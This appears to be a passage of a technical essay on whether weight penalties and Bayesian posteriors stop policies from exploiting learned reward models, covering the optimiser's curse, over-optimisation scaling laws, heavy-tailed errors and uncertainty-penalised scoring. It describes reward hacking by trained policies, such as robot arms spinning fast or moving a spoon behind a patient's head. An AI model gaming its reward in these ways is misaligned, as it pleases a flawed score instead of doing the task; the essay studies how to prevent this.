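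Empirical Bayes needs no test set because it estimates the typical size of the weights, not the error on particular inputs. But it estimates that size from the directions that are well determined by the data. In the heater example, nearly all the information used to estimate the λ of 0.019 came from the sum of the weights. Ridge then applied the same prior scale to the difference, which assumes that the scale suits both. That assumption can hardly be tested with the two readings.

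## Does shrinking a reward model stop a policy from exploiting it?

Shrinking every score by the same factor does not stop a policy from exploiting a reward model, because the order of the scores stays the same and the policy still moves towards the same mistakes. A penalty can change what the policy prefers only if it shrinks some parts of the score more than others, and it helps only if the parts it shrinks most are the wrong ones. Preference data often don't show which parts are wrong, and a stronger penalty can make a reward model easier to exploit. Researchers have measured over-optimisation in detail, but no published experiment appears to have measured how it changes with the strength of a penalty on the weights.

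### Multiplying every score by a constant

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant c doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling picks, because the same response still has the highest score. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as squeezing them between −1 and 1 with a tanh function.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, c does have an effect, but the developer could get the same effect by changing the KL coefficient κ. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the optimal policy π* in terms of the starting policy π₀:

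π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/κ)

Multiplying r by c changes the exponent to cr/κ, which equals r/(κ/c). The new optimal policy is therefore the one the original scores would give with a KL coefficient of κ/c. For example, suppose the starting policy is equally likely to generate two responses whose scores are three points apart. With κ = 1, the optimal policy generates the higher-scoring one 20 times as often. Either halving all the scores or doubling κ reduces this to 4.5 times.

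Some training set-ups remove c. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them. But the scale matters if the policy also receives a second reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy's reward is the environment's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times a learned human reward, so halving the learned scores would change the balance between the two.

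With orthonormal predictors, ridge divides every least-squares weight, and therefore every score, by 1 + λ, so no value of λ changes a best-of-n choice. The LASSO can still change the choice, because it subtracts the same amount from each weight. Suppose the least-squares weights are 3 and 1.5. A response with features (0, 2.1) then scores 3.15, and one with features (1, 0) scores 3. With λ = 1, the LASSO's weights are 2.5 and 1, so the second response scores higher, at 2.5 to the first's 2.1.

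### The optimiser's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, it would average about 2.

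Now suppose a policy writes ten responses, and their true values and the reward model's errors are independent and standard normal. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest score averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Only half of the variance in the scores comes from the true values, so the top-scoring response has a true value of half its score on average, or 1.09.

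Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this example the posterior mean is half of each score, as in ridge with λ = 1. The forecast for the highest-scoring response falls to 1.09, which is right on average. But the developer still picks the same response, which is worth no more than before.

Shrinkage can change which response is chosen when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose response A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and response B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If the true values have a prior variance of 1, each posterior mean is the score divided by one plus the error variance. That gives 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice. Over many pairs with these error variances, the responses with the higher raw score have an average score of 1.00 but an average true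 value of 0.32. Picking the higher posterior mean instead raises the average true value to 0.40, which equals the average posterior mean of the chosen responses.

That agreement between forecast and true value holds generally, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relies on it in a proof. If the reward model's score is the posterior mean of the true reward, any policy that learns about the rewards only from the comparisons has an average true reward equal to its average score. Over-optimisation, where more selection raises the score but lowers quality, can therefore occur only if the scores are not the posterior mean under a correct prior and likelihood. A penalty could in principle fix this if its prior is right in the directions that the data measure badly.

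### When length and quality move together

Suppose each response has a quality and a length, and the two numbers are equal for every response in the data. People care only about quality, so the true weights are 1 for quality and 0 for length. The data show only that the two weights add up to 1. If the weight on quality is q, the squared penalty is proportional to

q² + (1 − q)²

which is smallest at q = ½. Ridge with a small λ therefore gives quality and length weights of nearly 0.5 each. A response with length 10 and quality 0 scores 5, although it is worth nothing, and it beats a response with length and quality both equal to 4, which scores 4. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights equally. At half the size, the scores are 2.5 and 2, and the worthless response still wins.

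The L1 penalty doesn't determine the split either. For any q between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to q + (1 − q) = 1, so every such split has the same penalty, and they all fit the data equally well. The algorithm determines which one the LASSO returns, and it could put all the weight on length.

A few responses whose length and quality differ would provide the missing information, but a strong penalty can outweigh it. Suppose d², which measures how much information the data contain about a direction, is 1,000 along the sum of the two weights and 1 along their difference. The next table shows the ridge weights for noiseless data, with the penalty added to the summed squared error.

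| λ | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score of quality 0, length 10 | Score of quality 4, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 barely changes the fit to typical responses, but it makes the worthless response score highest. A moderate penalty would still reduce the average error if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, because the unpenalised weight on length would then typically be off by about 0.7 in either direction. But the penalty that prevents overfitting also pulls the model back towards rewarding length.

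How much harm this does depends on what the policy can easily produce. Suppose the quality and length of the starting policy's responses are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 1 and 9. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the average of each feature shifts by its variance times its weight, divided by κ. With weights of 0.5 and κ = 1, quality rises by 0.5 and length by 4.5. The correct weights would have raised quality by 1 and left length unchanged. The policy therefore improves by half as much as it could, and it would get worse if readers found the extra length a burden. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that policies amplify features such as length because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

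A developer who knows that length is the problem can put that information in the prior, whereas an ordinary weight penalty leaves it out. If the prior variance is v_q for the weight on quality and v_l for the weight on length, and the data determine only the sum of the two weights, length receives a share v_l/(v_q + v_l) of that sum. With v_l a hundredth of v_q, the worthless response scores 0.1 instead of 5.

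Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, target named shortcuts such as length and tone. One part of their method penalises the squared correlation between the reward model's scores and each shortcut. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and policies that depend less on the shortcuts. The method still needs some responses in which the shortcut and quality differ. If length and quality are always equal, any positive weights on the two produce scores whose correlation with length is exactly 1, so the penalty is the same for all such weights.

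Experiments with simulated robots show how serious the problem can be. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons, using weight decay and early stopping. They labelled the comparisons with a known true reward, so they could measure the resulting policies against it.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
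|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which matches the true goal until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the policy spun its arm very fast. Removing the irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task.

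Tien and colleagues chose the weight decay by its performance on held-out comparisons, and the reward networks fitted those comparisons well, so the failures were not ordinary overfitting. Held-out accuracy also did not reliably predict how good the policy would be. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy gave worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Adding a direct KL penalty to policy training made performance even worse. Their results show that a tuned penalty can fail, but they did not compare policies across different strengths of weight decay, so it is unclear whether another strength would have done better.

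### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

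They measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one. (This d is not a singular value.) For best-of-n sampling, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so their gold scores held up better under heavy optimisation.

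Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is the optimiser's curse. If a proxy score is the true value X plus independent noise Z, and both are Gaussian with mean zero, the expected true value at a given proxy score is that score times

Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

A Bayesian would shrink the scores by this same fraction, which is one half in the example of the ten responses. Gao and colleagues point out that if such noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments it eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep giving them higher scores after length has stopped helping. Shrinking every score by the same fraction corrects the forecast for noise but doesn't correct this error.

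Gao and colleagues also found that changing the KL coefficient κ did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Shrinking all the scores is equivalent to raising κ, so it too should stop the policy sooner on the same curve of gold score against distance, without improving the curve. This is still useful if the policy would otherwise go past the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that their result for the KL penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

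*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences. GPT-4's judgements stood in for true quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asks how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In its theoretical model, every response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

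σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

This ceiling holds however the developer fits the reward model, so no penalty or prior can raise it. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, it is 3.6σ if K is large enough not to matter, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.2σ. The theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about other responses. A real reward model generalises, so the ceiling does not strictly apply to it, but in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew roughly with √(log M). The formula also implies that the right KL limit grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

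### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters as well as their direction. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as the true utility plus an error. What a KL penalty can guarantee then depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

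Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance that a response's score has an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. A new policy produces such responses with probability 5/t and otherwise behaves as before. Their average error is 2t, so they add about 10 to the average score. With t = 1,000, they make up 0.5% of the new policy's responses, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.04. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is still about 10, but the divergence is only 0.00007. If the score under the starting policy were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

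Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the starting one. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They found a similar problem when they modelled optimisation as keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the utility and has sufficiently heavier tails, the average utility of those responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

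Multiplying the scores by a constant does not stop a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed error, because the error stays heavy-tailed at any scale. A bounded reward does prevent this in training with a KL penalty. But squeezing existing scores into a fixed range leaves best-of-n choices unchanged, because the order stays the same. A penalty on the weights does not strictly limit the score of a response with extreme features, though normalisation in a network may limit it if the reward head reads a hidden state with a nearly fixed norm.

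The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. The researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly Gaussian. Results for random strings of words were less clear. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.

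Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, relaxing the KL penalty lets utility grow without limit, as long as utility has no upper bound. They doubt that real errors are independent of utility. In the example of length and quality, the error depends on both features, so the proof does not cover it. Light tails therefore rule out one way of exploiting a reward model but not the others.

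### What experiments have not yet varied

A direct test would be to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different penalty strengths, optimise a policy against each, and plot true quality as optimisation increases. Each model's scores would also be rescaled to the same standard deviation, so that any difference came from uneven shrinkage and not from a change in the effective KL coefficient. No published experiment on language models appears to have done this with a weight penalty. Gao and colleagues varied proxy size, policy size, the amount of data and the KL coefficient. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varies proxy size, the amount of data and label noise.

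Gao and colleagues came close to testing this in a side experiment. Training a reward model for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score, while a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. If extra passes act like a wider prior, this suggests that the strength of the prior mattered little, though the gold model's labels had no noise for a prior to counteract.

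Christiano and colleagues' test without the squared penalty compared only two settings, though their normalisation had the advantage of removing differences in overall scale. The penalty alone did not prevent exploitation in another of their variants, which stopped collecting comparisons after the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and produced extremely long rallies.

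Some experiments penalise something other than the reward model's weights. Hong and colleagues trained policies against reward models whose scores were penalised. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed reward and adds two terms to the loss to restrain the correction. Without those terms, the policies earned less true reward and training was less stable. This is good evidence that some restraints on a learned reward help the policy, but these terms are specific to the method and differ from general shrinkage towards zero.

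Developers' experience of what is useful may partly explain the lack of direct tests. Lambert observes that researchers often add regularisers beyond the KL penalty to stabilise an experiment, then drop them in the next generation of models. Weight penalties would still be fairly easy to test, because a gold model can supply both the training labels and the measure of true quality. The labels would need realistic noise, and the policy would have to produce responses in which features that usually go together, such as length and quality, do not.

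## What is gained by keeping the whole posterior instead of its peak?

The full posterior shows how uncertain the weights are, which the MAP estimate does not. Its width distinguishes scores based on data from scores based mainly on the prior. Developers can use it to lower uncertain scores before a policy exploits them, or to decide which comparisons to collect next. Experiments give some support to both uses, but the results are uneven, and the width is only as reliable as the prior, features and likelihood used to compute it.

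### Where the posterior is wide

Suppose first that annotators rate responses directly, with Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that the reward is linear with a Gaussian prior of scale τ. Let X be the matrix with one row of features per response. Minus the log-posterior is then a quadratic function of the weights with curvature XᵀX/σ² + I/τ², where I is the identity matrix. The first part comes from the data and the second from the prior. The covariance of a Gaussian is the inverse of this curvature, so the posterior covariance is

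V = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

The score of a response with features h has mean w·h, where w is the ridge estimate, and variance hᵀVh.

The posterior variance along a direction with singular value d is τ² · λ/(d² + λ), where λ = σ²/τ². Ridge keeps a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of the least-squares estimate in that direction, and the remaining fraction, λ/(d² + λ), is the share of the prior variance that remains after seeing the data. Ridge therefore shrinks the estimate most in the directions where the data have reduced the uncertainty least.

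For the two heaters, with σ = 0.2 and τ = 1, about 1% of the prior variance remains along the sum of the weights and 94% along the difference. In the earlier case where the first heater is broken, the true weights are 0 and 2, but ridge with λ = 0.04 gives 0.93 and 1.09. If both heaters run for an hour, the model predicts 2.03 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the first runs alone for ten hours, it predicts 9.3 with a standard deviation of 7.1. The true answer is 0, but the large standard deviation shows that the prediction is unreliable.

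A feature that never appears in the data gets a weight of 0, like prompt length in pairwise choices, and the weight keeps its full prior variance, τ². If no response in the data cites an invented source and τ = 1, adding five invented sources to a response leaves its predicted score unchanged but raises the score's standard deviation to at least 5. Only the variance distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

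### Subtracting the uncertainty from the score

Pessimistic scoring replaces the mean score with

w·h − k√(hᵀVh)

where k is a positive number that the developer chooses. A correct posterior doesn't require this. Someone who wants the highest average reward should maximise the mean and ignore the width. The subtraction makes sense for a developer who fears a large loss more than they value an equal gain, or who doubts the prior.

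Suppose a policy learns to produce more and more of a feature whose weight has posterior mean m and standard deviation s. Each extra unit adds m to the ordinary score. Once the feature dominates the response, each unit adds m − ks to the pessimistic score, so producing more of it lowers that score when k is above m/s. For the broken heater, that threshold is 0.93/0.71, or about 1.3. For invented sources, m is 0, so any positive k is enough. In the earlier example where length and quality nearly always moved together, with λ = 9 and a noise variance of 1, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the worthless long response from 4.5 to 2.2 but the good one only from 4.0 to 3.8, so the good one now ranks higher.

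Pessimism doesn't change the order of candidate responses that are all equally uncertain. It also doesn't help when a weight is wrong but its posterior is narrow, and it lowers the scores of good responses that are unusual. Its effect also depends on whether the developer subtracts the uncertainty in a single score or in the gap between two scores. Choices between responses don't determine the overall level of the scores, so a single score can be very uncertain when the gap is not. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45.

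Early work estimated the uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds and treating their disagreement as the width of the posterior. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues optimised policies against either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, and found less over-optimisation in a test with a gold reward model. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), Yan, Lou and colleagues argued that using only the lowest score is often too conservative. They gave one network several heads, each outputting a mean and a standard deviation, and trained the policy on a mixture of the most confident head's score and the worst-case score.

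Later tests were less favourable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, then measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Two of the methods in the table, AdvPO and SignCert-PO, use the reward model's last hidden states. AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines these states with the training data to find a plausible range of rewards, then optimises against a pessimistic reward in that range. SignCert-PO is Ono and colleagues' own method.

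| Task and policy | Starting policy | No uncertainty penalty | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
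| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty in all four summarisation settings and better in both AlpacaFarm settings, where it roughly preserved the starting policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles because each had three members, all smaller than the single reward model, but larger members did not help with Pythia 1B. AdvPO beat the unpenalised method in five of the six settings, once by only 0.1 points. Several of the ensemble and AdvPO results come from a single run.

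SignCert-PO compares each response with others to the same prompt. If h̄ is the average hidden state of the group, a response's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄), and the sign of A determines whether training makes the response more or less probable. The smallest change to the head's weights that reverses the sign has length

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/ℓ, where ℓ is this length. This moves the advantage towards zero by ε‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if its magnitude was smaller than that. If the head's weights had the same variance in every direction, as they do under the prior, this shift would be a fixed number of standard deviations of the advantage. The method therefore resembles a correction based only on the prior's width, yet it beat AdvPO, which uses the training data, in every setting. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, since true quality collapsed with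 or without the method when the KL coefficient was 0.001.

### The Laplace approximation

The posterior from choices between responses isn't exactly Gaussian, but the Laplace approximation, mentioned earlier as a way to estimate the marginal likelihood, gives a Gaussian approximation to it. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at the MAP estimate. Despite its name, the approximation is unrelated to the Laplace prior and works badly with it, because that prior has a corner at zero, where the curvature is undefined.

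For a reward head with a Gaussian prior, the approximate covariance is

(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + I/τ²)⁻¹

where xᵢ is the difference between the two hidden states in pair i and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed choice. Pairs that the model finds hard to call contribute most. In the earlier case of three unanimous choices under a Gaussian prior with τ = 1, the approximation gives the score gap a standard deviation of 0.79, and the exact value is 0.80.

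The posterior's width also changes predicted probabilities. Suppose the score gap between two responses has a posterior mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. Using the mean alone gives a 95% chance that a person will choose the response with the higher mean score. Averaging the logistic function over the posterior gives about 80%, because the curve flattens at high scores, so a gap below 3 lowers the probability more than a gap equally far above 3 raises it.

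A whole network has too many weights for this, since the covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of them. One solution is to apply the approximation only to the low-rank adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which gives the adapters a Gaussian prior centred on zero and approximates the curvature to keep the matrix manageable. The method then treats the network's output as linear in the adapter weights near their fitted values, so its variance has the form JVJᵀ, where J contains the slopes of the output with respect to those weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Adam Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reward models.

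Samplawski and colleagues tested this method on question answering, not on reward models. They found that its performance was inconsistent across data sets and that it needed far more memory than the alternatives. Bayesian methods in general were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on small training sets, but this advantage disappeared as the training sets grew. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one number chosen on validation data, was often about as good. For a reward model, though, temperature scaling can only correct overconfident probabilities, so it cannot stop best-of-n selection from choosing a response whose score relies on the prior.

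### Four methods side by side

The most systematic comparison for reward models is *RewardUQ* (2026), which evaluates four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
- a model trained with DPO, run with 20 random patterns of dropout
- a single linear head with a Gaussian prior and a Laplace approximation.

The loss for the first method pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. If a feature is absent from the data, the heads keep their different starting weights for it, so their disagreement acts as the prior variance. Another term penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Without it, the heads could differ in the arbitrary overall level of their scores, which would inflate the apparent uncertainty.

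Each method gives a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts confident mistakes:

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong ones. A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident mistakes scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

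The experiments used three preference data sets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested the models on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest set. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that freeze the language model improved greatly when it had already been tuned as a reward model on 26 million pairs. When the starting point was a general-purpose language model, the two methods that adjust the language model itself did better.

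This is encouraging for the simple Gaussian prior, but RewardBench contains fixed pairs and *RewardUQ* did not train any policies. Its rankings therefore measure how well the intervals separate right from wrong answers on that benchmark, not whether they would restrain a policy. The intervals also ignore the correlation between the two scores in a pair, so a pair can count as unconfident even when the difference between its scores is well determined.

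### Choosing which comparisons to collect

The width helps in choosing which reading to take next, even if nobody subtracts it from a score. After the first two readings, the weight of the first heater has a standard deviation of 0.71. Another hour with both heaters on would reduce it only to 0.69, while an hour with the first heater alone would reduce it to 0.19. The householder can calculate both figures before taking either reading, because V depends on how long the heaters run and not on what the meter shows. When the data are choices, the calculation is less exact because the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities.

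Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied this idea to a reward model based on Pythia-70M, with a Laplace approximation for the roughly 512 weights in the final layer. The policy generates several responses to a prompt. The method draws a score for each from the posterior and picks the response with the highest score. It then chooses a rival based on how strong the rival looks and how uncertain its chance of beating the first response is. A parameter α weights these two criteria, from uncertainty alone at α = 0 to strength alone at α = 1. Another reward model, PairRM, provided the preference labels in place of annotators.

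| Selection of pairs | Accuracy, 1,400 comparisons | Accuracy, 3,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (uncertainty) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 1 (strength) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

The first column averages three runs and the second reports one. Active selection beat random selection in every case, but the random baseline got slightly worse with more than twice the data, so chance clearly has a large effect. The results also don't show that using uncertainty caused the improvement. In the larger experiment, the best setting ignored uncertainty when choosing the second response in each pair. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the model is accurate, though an accuracy of 63.5% is not very high. Posterior draws still chose the first response, and the experiment has no version that picks strong candidates without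 them. On a mathematical test function, where they could do 38 runs, an even mixture of the two criteria did work best.

Samplawski and colleagues found a reason for caution about the Laplace approximation. When they tested active selection, starting with ten examples and adding ten at a time, most Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning, but the approximation did not. They suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

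### A posterior over non-negative factors

The closest modern relative of a sparse prior on rewards comes from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They replace the usual reward head with a product of two lists of 1,024 numbers, none of them negative:

r = θ·Φ

The factors θ describe one response, and the weights Φ are the same for all responses. Both have a Gamma(1,1) prior, which is an exponential distribution, or the positive half of a Laplace distribution with b = 1. Because neither can be negative, a response that activates no factors gets the lowest possible score, whereas an ordinary head would give it a neutral one.

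The posterior has no exact formula here either. Duan and colleagues use variational inference, in which they choose a simple family of distributions (here the Weibull distributions) and find the member that best balances fit to the choices against KL divergence from the prior. The network outputs the distribution of θ for each response. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 1.3% longer than training an ordinary reward model.

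With Gemma-2B, test accuracy rose by between 5 and 13 percentage points:

| Test | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | Non-negative, 40,000 pairs | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | Non-negative, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, same source | 68.8% | 74.2% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 73.2% |

These are large gains, but the prior probably explains little of them. Duan and colleagues multiply the KL terms by 0.00001. For a loss averaged over 40,000 pairs, Bayes' rule gives the KL term for the shared weights Φ a multiplier of 1/40,000, or 0.000025, which is close to theirs. But each response has its own θ, so the KL term for θ should have a multiplier of about 1, which means the prior on the factors is about 100,000 times too weak. Reducing the multiplier tenfold left accuracy on RewardBench at 72.7%. Much of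 the improvement may come from the non-negative design, the extra layers or the random draws during training. The exponential prior also shares the Laplace prior's weakness as a full posterior, since it uses the same scale for irrelevant and important factors.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy there rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, which is worse than guessing. Something other than length must still be causing the model to score worse responses higher.

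Duan and colleagues also trained policies against a larger version of the reward model. They report average gains across eight benchmarks of 12.2 points for one policy and 6.6 for another. But their averages for the starting policies don't match the individual scores, and recalculating them gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5 comes from two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained policy to its starting model in 50% of cases and the starting model in 22%. This shows that the policy improved, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse. A best-of-n test gives more relevant evidence. When scored by a gold model, the ordinary model's choices eventually got worse, while the non-negative model's did not.

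### What the width leaves out

The first objection is that the posterior's width depends most on the prior where the data are weakest, which is where developers need it. The formulas in *RewardUQ* show how easily the width can be wrong. *RewardUQ* adds the linear head's penalty to an averaged loss, but computes the width from a matrix based on a summed loss, with the same λ. With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, the weights are fitted as if the prior scale were 0.04, but their uncertainty is computed as if it were 10. For a feature absent from the data, the stated width is therefore 250 times what the first prior implies. The matrix also leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which never exceed 1/4, so in well-measured directions the standard deviation is at most half what it should be. Neither problem need spoil a ranking on a benchmark, because developers can adjust the interval's multiplier, but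 the result is no longer the posterior of any single prior.

A clearer case is the reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, which reads N example preferences and outputs a distribution over the probability that a person prefers one response. A theorem gives the output that minimises the loss for one observed choice. With a flat prior and the penalty strength set to 1, the best predicted probability is (1 + N)/(2 + N), which is 67% for one example and 94% for sixteen. The formula depends on the number of examples but not on their relevance. A real network fits many pairs with the same weights, so the data do affect its confidence, but the target for each pair comes from the prior and the penalty schedule.

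The posterior's width also depends on the features, which a posterior over the head treats as known even if the process that produced them is uncertain. Under a linear head, the standard deviation of a score gap is proportional to the distance between the two hidden states, for a given direction. If the language model represents a correct program and a subtly broken one almost identically, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on their scores being almost the same. The large effect of the starting model in *RewardUQ* is evidence that this matters.

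A second objection is that the posterior does not account for errors that annotators share. If they all overrate confident prose, more comparisons narrow the posterior around the wrong weight. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry likelihood assumes that such errors are independent, but annotators may share them. Ensembles have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* found that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every member of the ensemble rewards it, as members trained on the same data often do.

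Approximate posteriors can also be too confident far from the data. In a linear model, the standard deviation of a score grows in proportion to the length of the feature vector, so extreme responses get wide intervals. But a language model's hidden states have a nearly fixed length because of normalisation, and under a Gaussian prior on the head the standard deviation cannot exceed τ times that length, however unfamiliar the text. A Laplace approximation also describes only the area around one peak, although a network may have many other sets of weights that fit the comparisons equally well but score unfamiliar text differently.

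The evidence on whether keeping the whole posterior reduces overconfidence is mixed. Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images and measured how confident models were in their wrong answers. Models with ordinary fine-tuning stayed confident, with or without weight decay, while those using most of the Bayesian methods, including the Laplace approximation, became much less certain. Temperature scaling did about as well. In *RewardUQ*, larger models gained less than expected on the ranking score, which the paper attributes to overconfidence, and the ensemble of small heads became much less reliable with a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model. Neither study measured uncertainty on text from a policy trained to score highly, where overconfidence would do the most damage.
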